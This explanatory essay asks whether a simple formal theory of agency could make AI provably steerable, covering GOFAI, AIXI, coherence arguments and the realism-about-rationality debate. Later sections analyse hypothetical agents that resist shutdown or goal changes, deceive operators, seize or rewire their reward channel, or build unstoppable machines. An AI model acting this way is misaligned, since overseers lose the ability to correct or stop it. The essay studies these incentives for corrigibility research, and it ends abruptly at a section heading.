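# Can a simple formal theory of agency make AI provably steerable, or must capable agents be irreducibly complex?

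## The question and the ideas it rests on

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics, and some philosophy, to study how a system can form beliefs, hold goals and choose actions well. Some of its founders hoped for a short, exact theory. Engineers would build a capable AI to fit the theory, then prove that people can direct, stop and correct the AI. Other researchers think that any system capable enough to matter must be too complex for such a proof. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and even their makers can interpret only a small part of them. An AI that fits such a theory would therefore have to be either a different kind of machine or a neural network built in a way that nobody has yet found.

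### Written rules and trained weights

Before neural networks became dominant, most AI researchers tried to program intelligence by hand. The philosopher John Haugeland named this approach "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 conversation with Pagondiotis, he traced it to the idea that intelligence needs a large stock of facts about the world and a flexible ability to reason from them. In a GOFAI system, people write both the facts and the reasoning as explicit symbols and rules. For example, one rule might be that if x is a tire and is neither muddy nor painted, then x is black. Anyone who doubts the rule can open the program, find the line and change it. Such a system is *transparent*, meaning that people can say what each part of it represents and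 does. Where they cannot, the system is *opaque*.

GOFAI ran into trouble with sentences that a child can follow. Haugeland uses an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, "The box was in the pen". A translation program has to decide whether the pen is a playpen or a fountain pen. Programmers can store the sizes of boxes and of both kinds of pen, but the program must still work out that size is the relevant fact, and the number of combinations of facts it might check explodes. If the previous sentence mentions missing microfilm, a tiny box inside a fountain pen becomes quite likely. Researchers worked on this problem of relevance for a generation, with results that Haugeland called "never better than dismal". He knew of no proof that GOFAI could not solve it, and he thought GOFAI's neglect of perception and practical skill was the more telling failure.

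Nobody writes a rule about tires into a neural network. A network is a long chain of arithmetic: numbers go in (codes for words, say), the network combines them with a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, and other numbers come out. Engineers begin with random weights, which they write as w, and choose a loss L(w), a score that is high when the network does badly on the training examples. Then a program repeats one small step a vast number of times:

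w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction where a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, so the program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The number η sets the size of the step. Because each step uses only a random batch of the examples, engineers call the method stochastic gradient descent.

For a language model, the examples are pieces of text and the task is to predict the next word or word fragment. Suppose the text reads "Tires are usually black" and the untrained network gives "black" a probability of 0.1. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 2.3. After training on a lot of text, the probability may have risen to 0.8 and the loss fallen to about 0.22. The network now completes the sentence correctly, although no line of its code states that tires are usually black.

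The number of weights makes them even harder to read. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a pseudonymous essay by 1a3orn (2023), gives 4096 by 512 by 1024 as typical dimensions for one block of weights, or more than two billion numbers. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

### Theory, learning algorithm and learned system

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, posted a remark on Twitter about the poor chances of mortal humans who try to secure billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* that "secure" here meant only secure against jailbreaks, the prompts with which users get a chatbot to break its rules. But 1a3orn had already noticed that in several places Yudkowsky and others state or strongly imply the broader claim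 that huge trained matrices are unintelligible and that researchers should therefore look for a more readable kind of system.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, found this confusing and asked whether the source code that people write for the alternative contains facts such as "tires are usually black".

If the code contains facts such as the color of tires, it will be enormous. Tires come in many types, some aren't black, and the black ones don't look black when muddy. Everything else in the world has similar complications, so the program would grow until it was itself more or less inscrutable. Byrnes's cautionary example is Cyc, a decades-long project to enter common sense by hand. If the code doesn't contain such facts, it must define a learning algorithm that will learn them. That algorithm might well be simple and legible, but so was the one used to train GPT-3.

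In this debate, "simple" can describe three things that are easily confused. A *simple theory of agency* is a short, exact description of how a capable agent forms beliefs, holds goals and chooses actions. Such a theory can be written down even if no existing machine fits it. A *learning algorithm* is the short program people write to change a system in response to data. A *learned system* is what the algorithm produces, such as a neural network with its trained weights.

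With GPT-3 the algorithm is short, the learned system is huge, and no accepted theory describes what the system will do. Other combinations exist. An old-fashioned spam filter of the type known as naive Bayes is simple in all three respects. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, then scores a new message by adding up one number per word:

log-odds of spam = log prior odds + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | ordinary mail) ]

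The learned system is a table with a row for each word, and a person can use it to see why the filter rejected a message. So learning does not by itself make a system opaque. But the filter is far too weak to be dangerous, and a central question in the dispute is whether a much more capable system could be as easy to understand.

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, thinks people could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but he expects that it would learn and modify itself until the result looked like noise. He is unsure whether starting from a short algorithm would then make the system any safer. A simple training objective also does not determine what goal the learned system pursues. For example, the exact formula for a language model's loss in the first stage of training is known, but the trained network might still contain its own search process aimed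 at a different goal. Researchers call this *inner optimisation*, and Wyeth suspects that even the simplest algorithms that grow into intelligence would be prone to it.

### What agent foundations studies

An agent, in this field, has beliefs, preferences and a decision rule. The beliefs are probabilities, and they include a *world-model*, the part of the agent that predicts what will happen, including the results of its own actions. The preferences are a utility function U, which gives every outcome o a number. The standard decision rule is to take the action a with the highest expected utility:

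EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o), summed over the outcomes o

A delivery robot can cross a bridge or go round by road. The road takes 30 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 60 if it is closed, and the robot's world-model gives a 70% chance that it is open. If the robot's preferences are only for a shorter average trip, it takes the bridge, which averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 minutes. If its owner changes the preferences so that only arriving within 45 minutes counts, the robot takes the road, because the road is certain to meet that limit and the bridge has only a 70% chance of doing so.

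This toy example shows much of the appeal of a simple theory. The owner redirected the robot by editing one component and could work out beforehand what it would do. A trained network has no known component labelled U, and nobody knows whether anything in it does the same job.

In the toy example, a stopped robot delivers nothing, so a capable robot with either set of preferences has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expect that most goals would by default give a smarter-than-human system incentives to deceive its operators and to resist attempts to change or debug it. An agent that does not resist shutdown, correction or a change of goal is *corrigible*.

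Soares and Fallenstein's paper set out MIRI's research programme. The institute released the first version on 23 December 2014, with a post entitled *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The paper used computer chess as its model of progress. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal way to play chess, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work back from the ends. No computer can build the full tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal method can say what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar foundations for intelligence as a whole. They saw an insightful but incomplete start in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, which plans by weighting every computable environment by its simplicity.

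Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing is not enough when mistakes could be catastrophic, and that engineers also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well in use. Part of their argument rests on a 2002 report by Bird and Layzell, who had set a genetic algorithm, a program that searches by trial, variation and selection, to design an oscillator. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have found that solution.

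They divide that understanding into two parts. One must know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and precisely why this practical system should solve it. Theorists could begin on the problem in 2014. They acknowledge that explaining why a particular machine solves it has to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist. No theorem about ideal agents can provide that explanation.

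### The hope in four premises

Hardly anyone in the debate proposes hand-coding every fact about the world, so refuting GOFAI does not by itself refute agent foundations. Yudkowsky criticised Cyc and similar projects for years. Soares and Fallenstein assume throughout that agents will learn about their surroundings, and they want agents to learn what to value as well.

It is harder to say what the hopeful picture does include. Wyeth describes it as the dream of a beautiful algorithm for intelligence that would ensure safety, and imagines a clean program with careful comments explaining its starting assumptions and decision rules. But he says he does not know exactly what alternative Yudkowsky had in mind. MIRI's early plan, as followers later described it, relied on proof rather than readability. The AI would rewrite itself many times, and people might not understand the final version, but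 they would trust it because of a proof that its goals had stayed the same.

To test the hope one has to state it more exactly, which takes a few more definitions. A system is *steerable* if people can point it at a goal they choose and can later stop it or give it a new one. Corrigibility is therefore part of steerability. A *specification* is the formal statement of what a system must do or must never do. A system is *provably steerable* if a theorem establishes that it is steerable, and the theorem's assumptions about the agent and its environment are out in the open. The hope then rests on four premises:

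1. A short theory of capable agency exists. It covers agents that can do demanding work in a world much larger than themselves.
2. Within the theory, one can prove that an agent is steerable. This requires a specification of steering that captures what people want from it.
3. The proof still holds after the agent has learned from data and modified itself. MIRI's work on "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goals, belongs here.
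4. Engineers can build a capable agent that the theory truly describes. Resemblance is not enough, since a theorem offers no guarantee about a machine that breaks its assumptions.

The hope depends on all four premises being true. If each had, for illustration, a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%. One premise can also fail while another holds. AIXI can be described on a single page, but no computer can run it. A trained network might accept correction in every test anyone thinks of, without a theorem proving that it always will.

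### What the opposing thesis claims

At full strength, the opposing thesis holds that no short theory can both truly describe an AI system capable enough to matter and allow a proof that people can steer it. The hope requires only that one exception be possible. The claim that present-day networks are opaque is much weaker, and someone who holds the hope can accept it. 1a3orn goes further, arguing that any model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to read at first, whatever its design, because its internal representations have to cover everything people write about. But he stops short of the full thesis, since he also insists that everything can eventually be understood.

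A good deal turns on the word "complex", which has at least three meanings here. One is *long to describe*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For a learned system there is a simple upper bound:

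K(learned system) ≤ length of algorithm + length of data + length of random seed + a constant

(The seed fixes the random choices made in training.) A short algorithm can thus produce a system that needs a very long description, with the extra length coming from the data. But a system with a short description can still be hard to understand. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, so in principle a short program could reproduce its weights exactly. The weights would still be just as hard to read. Length need not prevent a proof either. One can prove that a sorting program puts every list in order, however long and messy the list is.

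A process can also be complex in the sense of being *computationally irreducible*, which means that nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. Very short programs may have this property, so a simple theory doesn't rule it out. Irreducibility is an obstacle to any proof that depends on working out in advance what the agent will do, but other kinds of proof remain possible. For example, if a timer cuts off a program after an hour, one can prove that the program will stop without knowing what it will have computed by then.

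The last meaning is *made up of many adapting parts*. In complex adaptive systems, such as economies, ecosystems and immune systems, the parts change in response to one another, and the behaviour of the whole is hard to derive from them. A stock exchange can guarantee that trading will halt when prices fall by a set amount, even though nobody can forecast the prices. But traders who know the rule may rush to sell before the halt, so the rule can change how the market behaves even though the guarantee still holds. Similarly, a theorem about steering a capable AI rests on assumptions about the AI and its surroundings, and those assumptions may become false as the AI and the people and programs around it learn.

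## Whether a simple theory of rational agency exists

AIXI is the best-known candidate for the theory premise 1 requires, though Soares and Fallenstein saw this ideal agent as an incomplete start. Its definition is short and exact, and it applies to every environment a computer could simulate.

### AIXI's formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. AIXI lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number:

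aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

The round brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The line is easier to read from the right. Each q is a program that stands for one way the world might work. Given the agent's actions, it computes the agent's observations and rewards. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and one can think of it as the programming language for the candidate worlds. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), so a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1024 and every further bit halves the weight. The last Σ adds up the weights of all programs that fit a given history. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating max and Σ describe how the agent plans. It averages over what might happen, picks the best action in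 each case, and works back from the final cycle, much as Shannon's ideal chess player works back from the ends of the tree.

Ray Solomonoff devised the weights in the 1960s for pure prediction. If a machine read coin tosses as its program, any particular ℓ-bit program would come up with probability 2^−ℓ. Solomonoff's prior therefore favours simple worlds without ruling out complicated ones.

A small case shows the formula at work. An agent can press a left or a right button, and it has two presses in its life. Suppose only three programs exist:

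| Program | Length | Weight | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 4/16 | Left pays 1, right pays 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 2/16 | Left pays 0, right pays 1 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | Left pays 1 and right pays 0, but once the agent has pressed right, every later press pays 10 |

The calculation starts with just A and B. If the agent presses left first and A is true, it gets 1, presses left again and ends with 2. If B is true, it gets 0, switches to right and ends with 1. Starting with left therefore scores 4/16 × 2 + 2/16 × 1 = 10/16. Starting with right scores 2/16 × 2 + 4/16 × 1 = 8/16, so the agent starts with left.

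Program C changes the answer. Starting with left now scores 5/16 × 2 + 2/16 × 1 = 12/16, because A and C both give a reward of 1 for each press of left. Starting with right earns 2 if B is true. If right gives no reward, that rules out B, and the agent presses left next, which gives 1 under A and 10 under C. The score is 2/16 × 2 + 4/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 10 = 18/16. So the agent presses right, even though left is better under A, the most likely program, because a one-in-seven chance of a reward of 10 is worth giving up a likely reward of 1 on the first press.

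AIXI takes this sum over all programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that the result is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Other agents can do better in a particular environment. For example, if A is the true program, an agent that always presses left ends with 2, while the AIXI-like agent ends with 1.

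Hutter is not surprised that a one-line formula could cover so much. The map z → z² + c generates endlessly detailed fractals, and the complexity of chemistry emerges from an elegant physical theory. He grants that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, but he thinks ideal rational behaviour may still have a short description.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because its sum covers all programs. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever halt, so the sum can't be finished. Hutter describes AIXI as "only limit-computable". A computer could keep revising its answer and would eventually settle on the right action, but it could never determine that it had settled. Hutter and his colleagues built approximations. The most powerful by 2012,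 MC-AIXI-CTW, replaced the sum over all programs with a method from data compression and sampled possible futures instead of searching them all. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and Pacman without being given the rules. This is a success for the approach of starting from an ideal and approximating it, but MC-AIXI-CTW considers only a narrow class of computable worlds, so it does not have AIXI's optimality across all of them.

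### The choice of reference machine

The formula does not specify the universal machine U, and different machines give different weights because program lengths depend on the language. In theory, this hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length, and the number of mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes on a computable sequence grows at most in proportion to the length of the sequence's shortest program. Changing the machine therefore adds only a finite number of mistakes, but *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the bound can be arbitrarily large for any particular sequence.

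AIXI has no such protection. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent never sees what would have followed the action it didn't take. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turn that gap into a disaster. They pick any computable policy π, however foolish, and construct a world ν that looks exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of worlds, ξ, as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν pays zero reward for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell. They then choose a machine that gives the mixture

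ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be 0.1. After normalisation, ν has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 91%. Following π never changes that figure, because ν and ξ predict the same experience along the way. Any departure is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), about 0.09. So AIXI keeps to π for as long as π promises an average reward above 0.1. If π is a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will get a third of the bits right, and a coin would beat it.

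Leike and Hutter agree that a machine with this defect is unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. One could require that the machine and some ordinary reference machine be able to run each other's programs with short translators, but then one would need to define a natural reference machine. And by Leike and Hutter's own figures, programs for the ordinary machine need only about four extra bits to run on the dogmatic one when ε is 0.1.

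The same problem affects attempts to measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, with Solomonoff-style weights. AIXI gets the top score on its own machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that on another machine it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter had also cited AIXI's *Pareto optimality*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because whenever two policies act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other from then on.

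Some guarantees still hold. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and an agent that cares only about the next reward is not deterred by the threat of hell. Adding deliberate exploration can bring an agent's average performance close to optimal on any machine, but the agent then has to try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. It may also become trivially optimal by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad.

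*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but warns of the dogmatic prior in the same passage. Both judgements seem right. AIXI is an exact theory only after somebody has chosen the universal Turing machine, and for an agent with a finite life that choice can determine everything it does. AIXI is also not part of its environment and has unlimited time to compute, while premise 1 is about agents smaller than the world they work in.

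### Money pumps and what they force

Another approach to a simple theory starts from consistent preferences. Suppose a trading program holds an apple. It prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana and an apple to a cherry, and it will pay €1 for any swap it prefers. A dealer sells it the banana, then the cherry, then the apple. The program now has its apple back but is €3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle, which is called a *money pump*. An agent that assigns each fruit a fixed number and always prefers the fruit with the higher number can't be exploited this way, because preferences that follow the order of the numbers can't form a cycle.

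In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function U if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions. The delivery robot followed this rule. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (*completeness*), and its preferences must not run in circles (*transitivity*). Its preferences must not jump abruptly as probabilities shift (*continuity*), and mixing the same third gamble into both options must not reverse them (*independence*). If competition and exploitation weed out inconsistent agents, every highly capable agent should seemingly end up behaving this way, and a simple theory would follow.

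Completeness is a weak point. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that people can compare some goods only roughly. Someone may prefer a job as a lawyer at €61,000 to the same job at €60,000, yet have no preference between either and a career as a writer. If this person accepts swaps without strictly preferring the new option, a dealer could move them from the better-paid law job to writing and then to the worse-paid law job, for a loss of €1,000. They avoid the loss if they swap only for options they strictly prefer, because they then refuse the first offer. The usual money-pump arguments assume completeness, so they can't show that agents must have it.

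Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so it doesn't help a defender to answer that this cautious rule does too. If a utility function U assigns 1 to the one complete history in which the agent does exactly what it does, and 0 to all others, then even the fruit trader who loses money maximises U perfectly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2018. Coherence rules out behaviour only when someone adds an assumption about what U may depend on, such as money or the final state of the world. Most of the predictions then come from that assumption, which a theorem about consistency doesn't supply.

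Some critics go further and deny that agency is a natural kind, a category that reflects real divisions in the world and not just what people find useful. In their view, "agent" summarises many facts about how a system maintains its boundaries, models itself and processes information. This summary works well when people deal with each other but may fail for an AI. It would then be a mistake to assume that every real agent is becoming a utility maximiser, since humans and animals show no sign of doing so. Others reply that a kind is natural by the philosopher W. V. Quine's standard if a successful science needs it, and that agency meets this standard as well as many concepts in biology do.

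Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, find a related split across AI research. Realists treat intelligence as one universal capacity, measurable in any system, while pluralists see diverse capacities that depend on context. Leike and Hutter's theorems give the pluralists some support, since even a score that averages over every computable world depends on which machine supplies the weights.

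None of this rules out a theory of systems that do pursue goals. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build such systems, whether or not "agent" is a natural kind. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, adds that safety research is about goal-directed systems from the start, because people want AI to achieve goals for them and fear AI that has bad goals.

### World-models that competent agents must have

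Two more recent theorems start from what an agent can do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind consider an agent that must choose well after someone changes its environment. The environment is a causal model, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect. A change might fix a variable at a set value or shift it, and the agent knows of the change when it chooses. If its choices remain close to optimal across a large enough range of changes, an observer can use those choices alone to work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's reward. The model is exact if the agent is perfectly optimal. Richens and Everitt assume that the best choice depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent's decision does not alter the other variables that matter to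 its reward.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), which they wrote with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. The paper assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must be able to pursue long sequences of subgoals, with a success rate not too far below the best possible.

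The proof works by offering the agent something like bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with some unknown probability. The robot can aim for the door to open at most 60 times in 100 pushes or more than 60 times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot commits to the likelier one. If the robot's choice flips at around 70 as the threshold rises, its behaviour implies that the door opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the environment's full table of probabilities from the robot's behaviour alone. The guaranteed accuracy improves as the goals get longer. The method fails for agents that are competent only at goals one step ahead, and such agents may have no model to recover.

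These results support premise 1 more strongly than coherence arguments do, because they rule out whole classes of design. Any agent that is good at a broad range of long tasks must have the information in a world-model. But the theorems show that this information is present in the agent's choices and do not establish whether any identifiable part of the agent holds it, so a gigantic lookup table of correct moves would satisfy them. They also apply to small, fully visible environments and take the goal as given, so we cannot infer from them what an agent with its own goals would pursue.

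### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" in the best-known statement of doubt that a simple theory of rational agency exists. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* traces the long dispute that followed and notes that the participants never quite agreed on what it was about.

Ngo compared intelligence with two scientific concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a short equation for an organism's fitness in terms of simpler traits. Ngo thought this was because fitness depends on the organism's entire body, its genes and its surroundings. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be like fitness. The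 intelligence of humans and animals is messy, and so is that of neural networks, the closest copy anyone had made. He admitted that human intelligence works in many fields for which evolution never prepared it, which counts in favour of realism. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat without its fitness becoming any easier to formalise. AIXI didn't persuade him because he saw it as brute force, and he likewise wouldn't call physics a simple and powerful description of biology.

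Kosoy answered that she wants a simple theory of all possible minds, not of the human brain, which is one arbitrary example, as Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets. It is reasonable to expect a simple theory of fundamental physics, and to hope for one of which continents are possible, but not to expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She also appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. She argued that people use rationality to find the correct theory of physics, so rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics and ought to be at least as simple. Ngo replied that mathematics lets people analyse tic-tac-toe and is far more complicated than tic-tac-toe. He seems to be right, since a tool for finding simple theories need not be simple itself.

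Kosoy's appeal to learning theory is stronger, because it points to theorems that already exist. Suppose a learner has N possible rules to choose from and picks one that fits all m of its training examples. If the examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule's error rate on new examples from that source is at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

With a million rules, a thousand examples and δ = 0.01, the error rate is at most 1.8%. This bound holds without anyone reading the rule or knowing which one the learner picked. Ngo accepted that learning theory was evidence for realism, but he doubted that it had mattered much to the success of deep learning. A crude calculation for GPT-3 gives one reason for doubt. If each of its 175 billion weights counts as 16 bits and its roughly 300 billion training tokens (words and word fragments) are treated as independent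 examples, the bound is above 6, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Sharper bounds exist, and Kosoy noted that some successful deep learning methods adapt older algorithms that do have guarantees.

Kosoy's own programme seeks theorems of this type for agents. The usual measure is *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent collects than the best policy for its true environment would have collected. The aim is to prove that regret stays low across a wide class of environments, but that class can't include every environment. Leike and Hutter describe a world in which the first action leads to either reward 1 or reward 0 for ever. If nothing hints at the right choice, no learner can guarantee low regret. With Alexander Appel, Kosoy has also developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent reasons with sets of probability distributions. The method is for worlds too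 complicated to be described by any single hypothesis the agent could hold, the situation in premise 1.

Another participant in the debate objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. A method that takes about n^2.8 steps is more complicated, and those that take close to n^2.4 are much more complicated still. Kosoy accepted that intelligence might be like this, with no best algorithm, only longer and better ones. But she thought a theory could still define intelligence and predict how it depends on a program's length and computing time. Legg's theorem that powerful predictors cannot be short is a result of roughly this kind.

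### Evolution and better birds

Ngo replied that such a theory could be true but not very useful. Mathematical models of evolution are true, but they don't help anyone build better birds. They imply, for instance, that species that reproduce sexually adapt faster to new environments. A comparable result about intelligence might be that agents with more computing power do better in new environments, which would do little for safety.

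Kosoy thought birds were a misleading example because improving one means tinkering with a messy design that already exists. She preferred the example of cars. Engineers who want a car not to explode need chemistry and thermodynamics, particularly if explosions are too rare to show up in affordable tests. Her other example was cryptography, the design of codes, which in the 1960s looked like a messy craft with little use for theory. Cryptographers have since reduced the security of many different protocols to a small number of conjectures. Most of these are still unproved, but there is good reason to trust them because years of attempts to break them have failed.

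Cryptography is probably the hopeful side's best precedent. Cryptographers rely on proofs that rest on unproved conjectures, because everyone can see what the proofs assume. But they design their protocols to suit the proofs, and engineers don't design the inside of a neural network that way, so Kosoy's comparison works only if premise 4 is also true.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, disagreed with Ngo for another reason. In a later review of the debate, he said he thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that a different answer would not much change his view of MIRI's work. He argued that biologists without a theory of evolution should badly want one, even though nobody can compute the fitness of a particular bird, because the theory explains why living things have so much in common. Demski wanted an equivalent theory for agents. He also didn't think that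 high confidence requires a model that predicts everything accurately, since people who secure computers look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

In response to Demski's review, Ngo restated his doubt. He now saw the main disagreement as being about how much we can learn about the AI systems that people have reason to worry about by considering the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence. He argued that "perfect fitness" means nothing, even to someone who knows evolutionary theory well, and that "perfect rationality" may be just as meaningless. Demski partly agreed. He said that MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from decision theory and had been trying to take it apart, for example with *logical induction*, its method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not had time to prove or refute.

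Ngo has since written that his position shifted dramatically over a few years and that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticised. He thinks researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He also expects the principles of agency to be the same at every scale, so that evidence about firms, states and societies can improve work on AI, and vice versa. He places the study of intelligent agency in a tradition that includes Pascal on probability, Turing on computation and Darwin on evolution. Here he explains the direction of his change more than he argues for it. He offers no new theorem, and his earlier point about birds still needs an answer.

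### A theory precise enough to build from

Shah narrowed the question to whether any theory of rationality is precise enough for people to build layers of other ideas on it, and Demski accepted this as the real point of disagreement. A programmer can write x + y in Python without thinking about the machine code that performs the addition. Because that code almost always behaves as expected, programmers can build many layers on it and eventually produce a search engine. A rough theory can still support conclusions that follow from it fairly directly, as when biologists use evolution to explain why overusing antibiotics breeds resistance. But small errors accumulate from one layer to the next, and Shah guessed that a theory of rationality would always be too rough to support several layers.

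*Something like realism about rationality* breaks his case into steps. An imprecise theory is very hard to use for building things two or more levels above it. Real AI systems are at least that far above any mathematical theory of agents that are part of their world, and such theories will always be imprecise. The page then suggests that even a precise theory may be of little help with a system that people built without it. This last step does not depend on whether a precise theory exists, and it applies to the neural networks of 2026, which engineers made without any theory of agency.

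Demski would be content with less. He expects that learning to build agents from the ground up would also help people predict roughly what other AI systems will do, and a theory like Darwin's might be enough for that. It would not be enough for premise 1, because premise 2 requires proving theorems about a particular machine, and rough predictions about agents in general don't make that possible. Premise 1 needs a theory that is as exact as AIXI and also true of an agent that fits inside a computer and learns about a world bigger than itself, and nobody has produced one so far.

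## What it means to prove that an agent can be steered

Proving that an agent is steerable, as premise 2 requires, takes two kinds of theorem. One shows that we can give the agent a chosen goal, and the other shows that we can correct the agent later.

### Pointing and correcting

A theorem about pointing has this form:

for every goal g in G and every environment μ in M: V*(g, μ) − V(g, μ) ≤ ε

V*(g, μ) is the highest expected score, measured by goal g, that any agent could achieve in environment μ. V(g, μ) is this agent's expected score once people have directed it to pursue g. The difference is the regret that researchers in Kosoy's programme try to keep low. For the delivery robot, G might contain every address in a city, M every traffic pattern that leaves the main roads open, and ε might be two minutes. The theorem would then guarantee that the robot's average trip time to any address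 is at most two minutes longer than the best possible average.

For correction, suppose that people send a command at time t to switch from goal g to goal h:

for every g and h in G, every μ in M and every t at which the command arrives: V*(h, μ, t) − V(h, μ, t) ≤ ε

Both scores now count only what happens after t. Shutdown is the special case where h is the goal of stopping safely.

The formula for correction is too weak by itself. An agent that glues the stop button in place never receives a command, so it satisfies the formula even though nobody can correct it. An agent that builds a hundred machines without stop buttons before t may also satisfy it, because by then even the best possible agent could do little about them. A useful theorem must also show that the agent doesn't interfere with the command and that whatever it builds will obey. The Arbital wiki page *Utility indifference*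 sets similar conditions. The AI should want to keep the switch between its goals working, even if it can modify itself, and should not want to prevent or cause a button press.

Interference is hard to define exactly. A robot that delivers parcels well makes its own shutdown less likely, but nobody would call that manipulation. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example, in which an agent takes extra care to make a new machine obedient, which reassures its programmers.

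### A simple agent with reasons to resist

AIXI has a very short definition, but it would be hard to steer. It maximises the total reward it receives through its reward channel, so people can direct it to a task only by making the channel deliver more reward when the task goes well. If AIXI's observations come to favour models of its environment in which seizing the channel yields more reward than doing the task, it would choose to seize the channel. It would then have a reason to stop anyone who might cut the channel off.

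*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function can make a certain kind of agent corrigible in every world where it can both switch itself off and rewire its reward signal. The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Switching off makes every later reward 0. Rewiring makes the signal give a constant reward from then on, more than twice as large as any genuine reward. If γ is 0.9 and genuine rewards are at most 1 per step, leaving the signal alone is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Rewiring it to give 3 per step is worth 30. The agent therefore rewires the signal whenever it can, and it never switches itself off while carrying on is worth more than 0. The argument also covers agents that reason about their whole history, as AIXI does.

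The rewiring argument assumes that the agent values whatever reward it will receive after tampering. A robot whose utility function counts the parcels that arrive gains nothing by changing a number in its memory. But it still has a reason to resist a change of goal, because fewer parcels would then arrive. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent has this reason even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Neither argument depends on the length of the agent's description, so a simple theory of agency does not imply a safe agent.

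### Compensation for shutdown

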